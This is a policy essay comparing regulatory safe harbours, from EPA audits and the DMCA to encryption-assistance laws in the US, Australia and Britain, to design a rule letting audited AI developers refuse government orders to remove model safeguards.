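If EPA has a 10% chance of finding a violation, a company saves money on average by reporting it only when gravity makes up more than 90% of the fine. Paperwork violations usually pass that test because skipping a form saves little money. In GTE's case the gravity part was $2.38 million and the rest was $52,264, so reporting made sense as long as EPA had more than about a 2% chance of finding out. A factory that had saved millions by not installing pollution controls would still owe most of its fine after reporting, so it would do better to stay silent.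 Pfaff and Sanchirico lacked the data to test this explanation properly. They also suggest that some companies may report small violations to distract EPA from large ones, or that paperwork violations are cheaper to find.

A compulsion safe harbour could borrow this policy by letting a developer keep its certificate if it reported and fixed its own lapses. Calder would probably report a missing test record the same week. It would have much less reason to report that its model often fired without confirmation if the fix would take a year. The scheme should therefore treat a long list of self-reported lapses as weak evidence of honesty until someone has checked what the lapses are.

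The evidence on what happens after companies come forward is more encouraging. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) studied facilities that were subject to the Clean Air Act and had committed to police themselves under the policy. On average, these facilities had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and regulators scrutinised them less. But the working paper found evidence of these effects only at facilities with clean records, not at those with a history of problems. The abstract of the published version (Toffel and Short, 2011) reports that disclosing firms improved their compliance and environmental performance, but does not mention the difference between good and bad records. Companies chose whether to disclose, so some of the improvement may reflect the kind of company that volunteers.

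Toffel and Short explain why such programmes often fail to separate good companies from bad ones. A promise or code of conduct identifies a careful company only if a careless one would find it too hard to copy. Most voluntary programmes are easy to join, and regulators make joining even easier to attract members. A company risks more by reporting a violation to the agency that can punish it, so the regulator learns more from the report. By the same reasoning, a government that heavily subsidised safety certificates to help small developers would make the certificates less informative, unless the audits were hard to pass.

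### A policy that Cox did not carry out

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA) protects internet providers from paying damages when their customers share music and films illegally. To qualify, a provider must have "adopted and reasonably implemented" a policy of terminating repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances. Nobody approves the policy in advance. A court examines it only when a copyright owner sues, and the provider must then prove that it qualified.

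The Fourth Circuit's *BMG Rights Management (US) LLC v. Cox Communications, Incorporated* (2018) describes the policy that Cox, an internet provider with about 4.5 million subscribers, had for handling copyright complaints. Cox did nothing after the first complaint about a subscriber, sent warnings after the next six, and then restricted or suspended the account for progressively longer. It considered terminating the account only after the thirteenth complaint, and it reset the count every six months. It also limited how many complaints it would accept from one copyright owner in a day. Cox deleted millions of notices sent on behalf of the music publisher BMG without reading them, because they included offers to settle.

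Cox lost its protection because it did not follow even its own lenient policy. The court might have tolerated such a policy, since it said providers needed flexibility. The manager of the team responsible told staff to reconnect terminated customers, and called this "an unwritten semi-policy". Another email shortened it to "DMCA = reactivate". In September 2012 Cox stopped reconnecting people, but its terminations also fell from about 15 a month to less than one. Over the next two years it issued more than 500,000 warnings and temporary suspensions but terminated only 21 subscribers, at least 17 of whom had paid late or used too much bandwidth. One manager chose not to terminate a customer on a final warning, noting that the customer paid over $400 a month.

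In a compliance report, those 500,000 warnings would have suggested that Cox enforced its policy. BMG defeated the defence because litigation gave it access to internal emails and termination records, which an auditor reviewing a short list of documents might never see. The case also shows the value of making the company prove that it followed its policy. Cox argued that the emails concerned only four customers, but it could not produce one example of having acted on a final warning.

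A compulsion safe harbour could use the same condition and burden of proof. Calder holds the records, so if it refused an order, it would have to show that it had carried out its audited policy. The government would still have to prove that it badly needed the model and could not get another. This would work better than a general presumption in Calder's favour, which would leave the Pentagon to discover Calder's lapses from outside the company.

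The DMCA condition matters less now because of another case against the same company. In March, the Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) overturned a $1 billion verdict that record companies had won against Cox. A provider is now liable for its customers' infringement only if it encouraged the infringement or tailored its service to it, and knowing about the infringement is not enough. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that two justices agreed with the result but objected that the new rule removes any realistic prospect of liability, leaving providers little reason to keep meeting the DMCA's conditions. The majority replied that a safe harbour is only a defence and creates no duties. *Getting Online Copyright Right* also rejects the idea that the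 DMCA no longer has any effect. It is too early to know whether providers will abandon their policies, but the concern is reasonable for those that adopted one only to avoid being sued.

The same thing could happen to a compulsion safe harbour. If a court ruled that the Defense Production Act cannot override a usage policy, a developer would no longer need a certificate to protect that policy and might stop paying for audits. The ruling would protect developers' freedom to refuse, but it would end any safety work they did only to keep the certificate.

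### Private certifiers of privacy

The proposals for AI rely on private verifiers, which the United States has used longest in online privacy. Under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can approve private programmes to supervise websites and apps used by children. A company that follows an approved programme's guidelines counts as complying with the FTC's children's privacy rule. The programme must review each member at least once a year and discipline those that break its guidelines. A member can lose protection by breaking the guidelines or leaving the programme, and all members lose it if the FTC withdraws the programme's approval.

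Companies certified by Aristotle International could no longer claim safe-harbour protection after August 2021, whether or not they had done anything wrong. FTC staff had told Aristotle that it might not be monitoring its members well enough. Aristotle withdrew, and the FTC removed it from the approved list. The FTC could reasonably do this because the companies had only to obey the ordinary rule or join another programme. A developer in the middle of a dispute with the Pentagon would be in a much worse position if its verifier lost its licence. A compulsion safe harbour should give such a developer time to find another verifier, unless the problem lay in the developer's own audit.

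Evidence on how well children's privacy programmes work is limited and not encouraging. In *"Won't Somebody Think of the Children?"* (2018), Reyes and colleagues tested 5,855 Android apps for children, including 237 that they could link to an approved programme. They concluded that it was not clear certification had led to higher privacy standards. In 2025 the FTC amended its rule to make programmes report more to the commission and publish lists of their members, which should make it easier for outsiders to repeat such tests.

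TRUSTe, the best-known privacy certifier, sold seals for websites to display. It also ran a children's programme and checked companies under the EU–US Safe Harbor data agreement. It told the public that it reviewed certified companies every year, but the FTC alleged in 2014 that it had skipped more than 1,000 of these reviews between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 and to report more about its children's programme. In 2017 it paid New York another $100,000 over claims that it had failed to check children's websites properly for tracking by other companies.

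In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results*, Edelman (2011) tested whether sites with TRUSTe's seal were more trustworthy than those without it. He compared the two groups within a large list of popular websites, using ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that checked sites for harmful downloads, spam and similar problems. SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of the certified sites as untrustworthy, more than twice the 2.5% rate among the others. The difference remained when he compared only complex commercial sites.

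Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, meaning that the offer attracts the wrong applicants. Sites with something to hide have more reason to buy a seal than well-known shops, whose customers already trust them, and they can get one if the certifier checks little. TRUSTe mainly certified a site's privacy policy and practices, which is not quite what SiteAdvisor measured. A site could keep its privacy promises and still distribute unwanted software. But members of BBBOnLine, a rival seal with somewhat stricter requirements, were slightly more trustworthy than other sites, which suggests that the problem was weak checks rather than seals as such.

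The EU–US Safe Harbor had even weaker checks. European law restricts the transfer of personal data to countries with poor privacy protection. From 2000, an American company could receive such data if it told the US Commerce Department each year that it followed seven privacy principles. Most companies certified themselves. The FTC could act against false claims but brought no case until 2009.

The Australian consultancy Galexia examined the official list of Safe Harbor members in *The US Safe Harbor: Fact or Fiction?* (2008). The list had 1,597 entries, but only 1,109 remained after Galexia removed duplicates, defunct companies and lapsed certifications. Of these, 348, fewer than a third, met the most basic requirements, such as telling people how to take a complaint to an independent body. Another 206 companies claimed to belong but did not. Galexia mostly read public privacy policies and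 did not inspect how companies handled data, so most members failed on paperwork, which even an insincere company can usually get right.

### Security programmes and security products

Legislators have also used safe harbours to encourage better security. Ohio's Data Protection Act, in force since November 2018, gives businesses an affirmative defence against state-law tort claims alleging that poor security led to a data breach. To qualify, a business must have written and complied with a cybersecurity programme that reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as one published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The requirements vary with the size of the business and the sensitivity of the data. When a framework changes, the business has a year to update its programme.

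That grace period would suit AI developers, whose standards are likely to change often. Without one, every revision of a standard would briefly leave every developer unprotected, though a year is probably too long to allow for adopting a safeguard against a newly discovered danger. Ohio doesn't certify or inspect programmes. As with the DMCA, a court looks at the programme only after something has gone wrong. Utah and Connecticut have passed similar laws, although Connecticut's protects only against punitive damages. No published study seems to show whether any of these laws reduced breaches.

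Congress took a more cautious approach to health data in January 2021. Public Law 116-321 amended the law behind the HIPAA rules, which govern how hospitals, insurers and their contractors protect patients' records. When the Department of Health and Human Services investigates one of these organisations, it must consider whether the organisation had recognised security practices in place for the previous 12 months. If so, the department may, but need not, reduce a fine, end an audit early or ask for milder remedies. The statute does not set the size of the reduction. The department cannot increase a fine because an organisation lacked these practices.

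The 12-month condition is a good defence against compliance that exists only on paper. A hospital cannot write a policy the day after hackers break in and claim credit for it, because it has to show what it did over the previous year, with evidence such as staff training, software updates and access logs. An AI developer would have more trouble with a fixed period because its models change so often, but it could show a year of consistent practice across several models. The weakness of the HIPAA approach is that a hospital deciding whether to spend $5 million on security cannot calculate how much the spending would reduce a future fine, so the statute may add little to the reasons it already has to invest.

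The SAFETY Act of 2002 is much closer to product testing. After the attacks of September 2001, companies hesitated to sell anti-terrorism products because a single failure could bankrupt them. The Act lets the Department of Homeland Security approve individual technologies, including scanners, software and services such as guarding a stadium. Basic approval, called designation, caps the seller's liability after an act of terrorism at the amount of insurance the department requires it to carry, and rules out punitive damages. A higher approval, called certification, also gives the seller a presumption that it can use the government contractor defence. A plaintiff can overcome that presumption only by showing that the seller committed fraud or wilful misconduct when giving information to the department.

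To certify a technology, the department must conclude that it will perform as intended, conforms to the seller's specifications and is safe for its intended use. A designation lasts five to eight years, but it ends automatically if the seller changes the product in a way that significantly reduces its safety or effectiveness. The same rule would suit AI models, though someone would have to test each update to find out whether it had made the model's safeguards much weaker.

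Courts have hardly tested the Act's liability limits. In 2017 a gunman in a Las Vegas hotel killed dozens of people at a festival below. The hotel's owner, MGM, later sued more than 1,000 victims, asking courts to rule that the Act barred their claims because a security contractor at the festival held a certification. The homeland security secretary had not declared the shooting an act of terrorism under the Act. MGM settled with the victims for up to $800 million before any court ruled on that argument. There is little evidence on how a court would treat a certificate, or on whether approved products work better in an attack. The Act may well have brought more products to market, which was its main purpose.

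### What went with real compliance

The table leaves out TRUSTe, which was a certifier working under two of these regimes.

| Regime | What a company must do | What it gets | Who checks | How it loses protection | Evidence on results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPA audit policy | Find, report and fix violations | Much lower fines | Itself, then EPA | Repeat violation, serious harm, late report | Mostly minor disclosures; improvement at sites with clean records |
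| DMCA | Carry out a policy on repeat infringers | No damages for customers' infringement | A court, if sued | Not applying the policy | Cox's policy was a sham; no general measure |
| Children's privacy | Follow an approved programme | Counts as obeying the FTC's rule | The programme, yearly | Breaking guidelines; programme loses approval | Little sign of better privacy |
| EU–US Safe Harbor | Declare that it follows seven principles | Lawful transfers of European data | Mostly itself | Lapse or false claim; annulled in 2015 | Under a third met basic rules in 2008 |
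| Ohio | Follow a recognised security framework | Defence to breach lawsuits | A court, if sued | Not complying with its programme | Very thin |
| HIPAA, 2021 | Use recognised practices for 12 months | Possible leniency | The health department | No proof of use | Very thin |
| SAFETY Act | Get a technology approved | Limited liability after terrorism | Homeland Security, beforehand | Fraud, expiry or a significant change | Hardly tested |

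The worst results came from regimes in which nobody checked companies' statements about themselves, or in which the checker depended on the companies for its income. Paid certifiers and self-certification missed problems that outsiders found with fairly simple tests. Edelman used a website rating service and Galexia read public web pages. Neither needed inside access, so the certifiers could have found the same problems if they had wanted to. Similarly, in the Gujarat experiment, the same audit firms reported more pollution once plants no longer chose and paid them. An AI scheme could let any qualified researcher test a certified model's safeguards and report failures to the verifier.

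Fewer safe harbours have had better results. Strict entry rules gave BBBOnLine's seal a small positive value. EPA's policy was associated with lower pollution at facilities that already had good records, and it excludes companies that repeat the same violation. It would be sensible for a safe harbour from compulsion orders to similarly refuse a certificate to a developer that had recently broken its safety policy. New companies with no record might qualify through a deeper audit instead.

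However, a poor record should not exclude a developer permanently. In the EPA study, facilities with a history of violations did not clearly improve, but the scheme gave regulators a reason to keep inspecting them. An AI developer that could never earn a certificate would have no reason to let an auditor in. A probationary period with more frequent checks, and protection only for safeguards that a second team had tested, would give it some reason to do so.

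It is hard to tell whether a strong reward produces better compliance than a weak one. The DMCA offered complete protection from damages that could reach a billion dollars, yet Cox did not follow its own policy, apparently because it expected to get away with it and wanted to keep subscribers. HIPAA's reward is small and uncertain, but nobody has published a comparison of organisations that did and did not respond to it. The regimes also differ in too many other ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of the reward.

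The three security regimes offer useful statutory wording, but they are not evidence that a safe harbour improves security. Breaches depend partly on luck, so even with good data, a researcher would need to study many companies over several years to detect an effect. Researchers would face the same difficulty with AI disasters, which are rarer, and would have to use substitutes, such as how often a model's safeguards fail in testing. Congress should require verifiers to publish those figures from the start.

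### Penalties for the past and demands about the future

All the regimes in the table limit what a company pays for something it has already done. EPA may forgive most of the fine for a leak, but the company still has to stop the leak. A provider with DMCA protection owes no damages, but a court can still order it to cut off a particular subscriber. Ohio's defence applies to lawsuits, and a regulator can still order better security. In each case the government can still tell the company what to do next. A compulsion safe harbour would limit that power, so the state would have to give up much more.

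A mistake therefore has different consequences. If EPA forgives a fine it should have collected, the public loses some money, which the agency can sometimes recover by showing that the company lied. If a court wrongly upheld Calder's refusal, the Pentagon would go without the model during the weeks it wanted to use it, and no later payment could make up for the loss. That is a good reason for the emergency override, which liability safe harbours do not need.

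The judges in BMG's lawsuit needed to know whether Cox had carried out its policy between 2012 and 2014, which they could establish from emails written in those years. A judge in Calder's case could settle whether Calder had followed its policy in the same way, but would also have to predict what would happen if the Pentagon used the model without the safeguard, and what would happen if it could not use the model at all. Calder's clean record would help very little with either prediction. The experience of other industries is therefore a fairly good guide to who deserves a certificate, but it offers little help in deciding what the certificate should be able to block.

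Critics of liability protection for AI worry that companies will buy audits to escape responsibility. One group called this "liability-washing", according to *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024) by NTIA, the federal agency that advises the president on telecommunications. A safe harbour from compulsion orders that did not limit lawsuits would mostly avoid the problem, especially if Congress made the audit certificate inadmissible in those lawsuits.

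An agency's promises are also less reliable when they concern its future demands. EPA's audit policy is only a guideline, and Pfaff and Sanchirico note that it contains no promise a company can enforce. Companies still report violations under it, probably because EPA deals with thousands of them and would soon stop receiving reports if it broke its word. The Pentagon might want only one model from one developer in one crisis, so it would have much less to lose by breaking a promise. A defence secretary's guideline that the department would respect audited safety policies would therefore protect Calder only until the department urgently wanted Calder's model.

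The EU–US Safe Harbor required certified companies to set its seven privacy principles aside whenever these conflicted with American national security or law enforcement requirements. Even a company that followed all seven could not protect a European's data from a lawful order to hand it over. In 2015 the EU's highest court annulled the European decision behind the framework, in a case that the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems brought after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance. The court did not need to ask whether companies were keeping their promises to reach that ruling.

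Better audits of the companies would not have fixed that defect. The EU and the United States replaced the framework in 2016, and the court annulled the replacement in 2020, again largely because of American surveillance powers. The current agreement dates from 2023, and the EU's General Court upheld it in September 2025. It depends on an executive order in which President Biden limited what intelligence agencies may collect and created a special court to hear complaints. So the negotiators eventually had to limit the government, but they did it through an order that a later president can revoke. A safety certificate would share the original Safe Harbor's weakness if the law let a compulsion order override it, and the current agreement's weakness if its protection came only from the executive branch.

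## Existing legal limits on compelled assistance

Telephone and technology companies resisted government demands long before Anthropic did, usually when police or intelligence agencies wanted to intercept a call or open a locked device. Several laws now limit what officials may make these companies build. None of the main examples bases this protection on the safety of a company's products, although one American statute has a safe harbour similar in form to the proposed one.

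### A wiretap law that leaves design to the companies

Under the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA), telephone carriers must build networks that can isolate a customer's calls and deliver them to the government when a court orders a wiretap. The section of the U.S. Code that sets this duty, *Assistance capability requirements* (1994), does not let law enforcement agencies require a specific design or stop a company from adopting a feature. A carrier must decrypt a customer's communication only if the carrier supplied the encryption and has the information needed to decrypt it.

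CALEA itself would give an AI developer little protection from compulsion orders. It exempts information services, which probably include a hosted AI model, from the duty to build in wiretapping capability. Its limit on officials dictating design applies only to their powers under CALEA, so it would not block an order under the Defense Production Act.

CALEA also contains a safe harbour, in the part of the code that begins with *Systems security and integrity* (1994). A carrier complies with the duty to make its network wiretap-capable if it meets a public technical standard that an industry body has adopted for the purpose. An agency that thinks the standard is too weak can ask the Federal Communications Commission to set a better one. The FBI did so in the late 1990s, and in 1999 the commission told carriers to add several of the features the FBI wanted. The following year, a federal appeals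 court sent some of these requirements back to the commission because it had not properly considered cost and privacy.

The safe harbour in the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act is probably the nearest thing in American law to a compulsion safe harbour, since a company that meets conditions set in advance gains protection from further demands. But a carrier earns this protection by preparing to help the government, whereas an AI developer would earn it by being careful with its models. The carrier also needs no prior audit. A similar rule could help AI developers because officials have to challenge the industry's technical standard, so no single company has to face them alone. Such a challenge took years for telephone networks, which would be far too slow for an urgent military order.

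Under CALEA, a court can enforce the wiretap duty only if the government has no reasonable alternative and the company could reasonably comply. When the court sets the deadline and conditions, it must consider whether the company tried in good faith to comply on time. Good faith can therefore get a company more time, but doesn't give it a right to refuse.

### Apple's refusal to write software for the FBI

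In February 2016 a federal magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to help the FBI open an iPhone used by one of the two attackers who had killed 14 people in San Bernardino. The FBI wanted to guess the passcode, but the phone might erase its data after ten wrong guesses. The judge told Apple to provide software that would prevent the erasure, remove the delays between guesses and let the FBI enter them electronically. Apple could make the software work on that phone alone and keep it on its own premises.

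The government relied on the All Writs Act, which lets federal courts issue orders they need to exercise their powers. In the leading case, from 1977, the Supreme Court upheld an order that made a telephone company help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialled. The Court found that the order did not burden the company unreasonably, because the company already used such devices itself and the FBI had offered to pay. Judges have since asked how closely a company is connected to the case, whether the order would burden it unreasonably, and whether the government needs its help.

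Apple estimated that the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. The government replied that this was a small burden for a company that writes software every day. Apple argued that the court should also consider the consequences, because police forces across the country would ask for the same help and each request would make its customers less secure. It also argued that forcing it to write code violated its freedom of speech.

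This disagreement about what counts as a burden would matter even more for AI. Retraining a model to help with dangerous pathogens might cost a large developer little compared with the harm if someone stole the model. If judges counted only engineering costs, the richest developers would have the weakest grounds for refusing, however dangerous the retrained model would be.

No appeals court settled the question. The day before the hearing in March, the government asked for a delay because an outside party had shown it a possible way into the phone. A week later it had the data and dropped the case. The New York magistrate who refused a similar request had relied partly on CALEA's limits. The government appealed, but dropped that case too when someone supplied the passcode.

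The FBI told a court that it could not open the San Bernardino phone without Apple. In 2018 the Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI had not asked all of its own specialists before going to court. If a safe harbour has an exception for cases where the government has no other supplier, a judge should therefore ask what officials have tried.

### Australia's ban on systemic weaknesses

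In 2018 Australia gave its police and intelligence agencies new powers over communications companies, which now form Part 15 of the *Telecommunications Act 1997*. An agency can make a technical assistance request, which the company may refuse. It can also issue a technical assistance notice, which compels the company to use an ability it already has. Only the attorney-general can issue a technical capability notice, which can require the company to build a new ability, and a second minister must approve it.

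Under section 317ZG, no request or notice may make a company build a "systemic weakness" into a form of electronic protection, or stop it from repairing such a weakness. The ban covers building new ways to decrypt data and anything that makes systemic methods of encryption or authentication less effective. Any part of a notice that breaks the ban has no legal effect.

The Act defines a systemic weakness as one that affects a whole class of technology, and excludes one that a company introduces only into a particular person's devices or accounts. So the government can sometimes make a company tamper with one suspect's phone. Even then, the company cannot do anything likely to create a material risk that an unauthorised third party could access other people's information.

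A model's refusal to answer a question is not electronic protection in the ordinary sense, so the ban would probably not cover it. But Congress could borrow the test of risk to third parties and forbid any order to alter a model if the change would create a material risk of outsiders obtaining a dangerous capability. That would suit safeguards against biological weapons, because a criminal could steal the altered model. It would suit Calder's confirmation step less well, because a thief without a weapons system would gain little from a model that fires without confirmation, and the people most at risk would be bystanders when the Pentagon used it. If Congress extended the test to harm that the military might cause, a developer could object to almost any weapon.

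The attorney-general must normally give a company at least 28 days to respond to a proposed capability notice. During that time the company can demand an independent assessment under section 317WA. The attorney-general then has to appoint a technical expert with a security clearance and a former judge who served for at least five years. They consult the company and the agency, and consider whether:

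- the notice would create a systemic weakness, which must carry the most weight
- its demands are reasonable and proportionate
- the company could comply in practice
- compliance is technically feasible
- a less intrusive measure would work

This procedure would address some of the difficulties in Calder's case. These assessors can examine the actual order, whereas an auditor examines a developer before anyone knows what the government will demand. The expert can also read classified evidence without waiting 18 months for a clearance.

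But the attorney-general chooses the assessors and only has to "have regard to" their report, so the notice could go ahead even if both opposed it. The company receives a copy of the report, which would help it in court. In urgent cases the attorney-general can shorten the 28 days. A notice lasts at most a year unless the company agrees to extend it, but the attorney-general can replace an expiring notice with one in the same terms. The attorney-general must consult the company again before doing so, but the company doesn't get a new right to an assessment.

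It is hard to know how well these limits work, because a company that reveals a notice without authority commits a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. It may publish only totals covering at least six months. Law enforcement agencies made 11 voluntary requests in 2019–20 and issued no compulsory notices, according to iTnews' *Law enforcement used encryption-busting laws 11 times last year*. In 2023–24, the New South Wales police alone made 47 requests, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). The Australian Federal Police issued its first two assistance notices that year, and only the New South Wales police had used the compulsory powers before, according to InnovationAus' *AFP uses encryption powers to order technical assistance*, which cites the government's annual figures.

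The Nightly's *Encryption hampers ASIO and police operations and tech companies won't talk* reports that the federal police had issued at least one capability notice, but it may have confused these with assistance notices. If so, police may never have given a company a reason to ask for the assessors. The small number of notices could mean that the limits make officials cautious, or that companies agree to voluntary requests because they know a compulsory notice could follow, much as the threat of the Defense Production Act can work without an order.

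### Britain's secret notices and Apple

British law has no ban on systemic weaknesses. Under the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, the home secretary can give a communications company a technical capability notice, which may require it to remove encryption it has applied. The home secretary must consider the notice necessary and proportionate, consult the company, and take into account the likely benefits, the number of users, the cost and the technical feasibility. A judicial commissioner must also approve the notice. The company can ask for a review and need not comply in the meantime, but it must not make changes that would reduce its existing ability to help.

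These rules require officials to weigh a notice's benefits against its harms, but they don't rule out any kind of demand. A notice that weakened security for every user could still be lawful if the home secretary and the commissioner thought the benefits large enough.

The Home Office gave Apple such a notice in January 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor*. The notice required access to data that Apple users worldwide had stored on iCloud, including data covered by Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that prevents even Apple from reading most of a user's files. The notice was secret until the Washington Post reported it in February. A few weeks later, Apple stopped offering the feature to new users in Britain and said existing users would have to turn it off, according to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*.

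Apple also challenged the demand in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. The Home Office wanted to keep even the existence of the claim secret, but the tribunal refused. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. The Financial Times reported in October that the Home Office had issued a new order in September, and Computer Weekly reports that it covered only British users. The tribunal then dismissed Apple's claim because circumstances had changed. Apple brought another claim in July 2026.

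On 19 November the tribunal confirmed that the Home Office had given Apple a notice, and held that the government had not shown that admitting this would damage national security (The News' *UK tribunal confirms government order requiring access to Apple data*). It has yet to decide whether the demand was lawful. Both sides expect the main hearing in the first half of 2027, according to the tribunal's judges (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). The order still stands, and British users still can't have the feature, according to TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple's encryption backdoor order*.

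The British government's only retreat so far seems to have come from American diplomatic pressure. An American developer in a dispute with its own government could not rely on such pressure. Apple could also avoid building a back door by withdrawing the feature, though this probably gave the Home Office some of what it wanted, because Apple can read much of the data that British users store without the feature. Withdrawal would be less useful against a rated order, which would require the developer to supply the product.

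The secrecy would cause particular trouble for a scheme based on audits. A company that receives a British notice may not reveal it to anyone without the home secretary's permission. Carmichael and colleagues quote a letter in which two members of Congress wrote that Apple had permission to brief the American vice president and attorney general, but not Congress. If a developer had to retrain its model under an order like this, it might be unable to tell its auditor, and its certificate would then describe a safeguard that no longer existed. A compulsion safe harbour should give developers the right to show any order to their auditor and to a court.

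### Refusals based on conscience

American health-care law protects some providers that refuse to take part in certain procedures, but it does not limit what a government may ask of the rest of the industry. Under the Church Amendments, which Congress began passing in 1973, public authorities may not use a hospital's receipt of certain federal funds as a basis for making it provide abortions or sterilisations that it opposes on religious or moral grounds. The later Weldon Amendment, which Congress attaches to annual spending laws, denies some federal money to agencies and state governments that discriminate against doctors, hospitals or insurers for refusing, for any reason, to provide, pay for or refer patients for abortions.

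Neither law makes a hospital's right to refuse depend on the quality of its care. A hospital with a terrible infection rate can refuse as freely as the best in the country, because both laws are based on the idea that it is wrong to make people take part in something they oppose.

Such a rule would have protected both of the limits Anthropic was defending, including the one on surveillance, which no audit could justify. It would not necessarily protect every arbitrary restriction, since Congress named the procedures that hospitals may refuse and could also name the military uses of AI that developers may refuse. However, a hospital declines to do something itself, while a usage policy restricts what a customer does with a product, so the developer looks more like a company selling surgical instruments than a surgeon. But a model that compiles profiles of Americans is doing the work, often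 on the developer's own computers, so the comparison with a surgeon isn't absurd.

The conscience laws are harder to enforce. In 2010 a federal appeals court held that a nurse could not sue under the Church Amendments after her hospital allegedly made her assist with an abortion. She had to rely on the federal health department, whose interest in such complaints varies with the administration. A developer would need its own right to sue under a safe harbour, because the administration itself would be violating it.

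### Limiting the order or qualifying the company

Each of these approaches would treat Calder's two orders differently if Congress adapted it to AI:

| Rule | Order to drop the contract terms | Order to retrain the model |
|---|---|---|
| No dictating design, as in CALEA | No protection | Strong protection |
| No unreasonable burden, as argued in Apple's case | Very little, since the change costs almost nothing | Depends on whether judges count the danger |
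| No systemic weakness, as in Australia | No protection | Only if outsiders could misuse the altered model |
| Official weighing, as in Britain | Depends on the official | Depends on the official |
| Conscience | Protection for listed uses | Protection for listed uses |
| Audited safety policy | Protection for limits the certificate covers | Protection for limits the certificate covers |

The first three rules, like the existing grounds for rejecting a rated order, limit the order itself. They would help any developer, including a small one that could not afford an audit, and nobody could get around them by faking a certificate or threatening an auditor. But they would do little to protect contractual limits.

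Limits on orders can change how companies design their products. CALEA does not require a carrier to decrypt communications if it holds no key. In 2014 Apple changed the iPhone's software so that the company could no longer bypass a customer's passcode. A ban on orders to remove trained-in safeguards would encourage developers to enforce their limits through training instead of contracts. That would help with customers whom nobody can monitor, such as the Pentagon, but would work badly for limits that are hard to train in, such as Calder's ban on profiling.

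These rules give developers no reason to test their models more thoroughly or guard their weights better. A protection earned through audits could do that if the audits were good enough, but it would not protect the public from dangerous orders to developers that hadn't earned it. Suppose the government told a careless developer to make its model give detailed help with pathogens. Without a certificate, the developer would have to obey, and its poor security would make the altered model unusually easy to steal. The public would need protection from that order more than from the same order to Calder. This danger is realistic because compelled access can attract thieves. In 2024 the FBI said that hackers linked to China had broken into American telephone companies and copied information that the government had sought under court orders.

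It therefore makes little sense to require an audit before a developer can refuse to create a danger to outsiders. The case for requiring an audit is much stronger for limits that these rules don't protect, such as a contract term on autonomous weapons. In that case the government is asking to use an existing product lawfully, so before Congress lets the supplier delay a military operation, it might reasonably want proof that the supplier has measured the risk.

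An audit would also help to establish whether a model's refusal is a safeguard, which engineers may disagree about. Encryption laws mostly avoid this problem because engineers can usually agree on whether a change would break encryption. If a model refuses to discuss a virus with a military vaccine laboratory, the refusal might prevent a disaster, or it might result from bad training, in which case removing it would improve the model. Assessors who first saw the model after an order arrived would struggle to tell which in 28 days. An auditor's earlier tests would give them a starting point.

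Congress could combine the two designs. It could forbid any order that would create a material risk of outsiders obtaining the means to cause mass casualties. Like Liccardo's amendment, this ban would protect developers without requiring an audit. Audited developers would also get a presumption in favour of their listed contractual limits. As with the supply-chain statutes, the wording would have to stop courts from holding the lack of a certificate against a developer that relied on the general ban.

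A more cautious Congress could follow CALEA and reward a good record with more time. An audited developer would get only a hearing and a longer deadline before it had to drop a contractual limit. This would reward safety work less but be easier to pass, because a mistaken ruling about the audit would delay the Pentagon's access to the model by a few weeks rather than deny it altogether.
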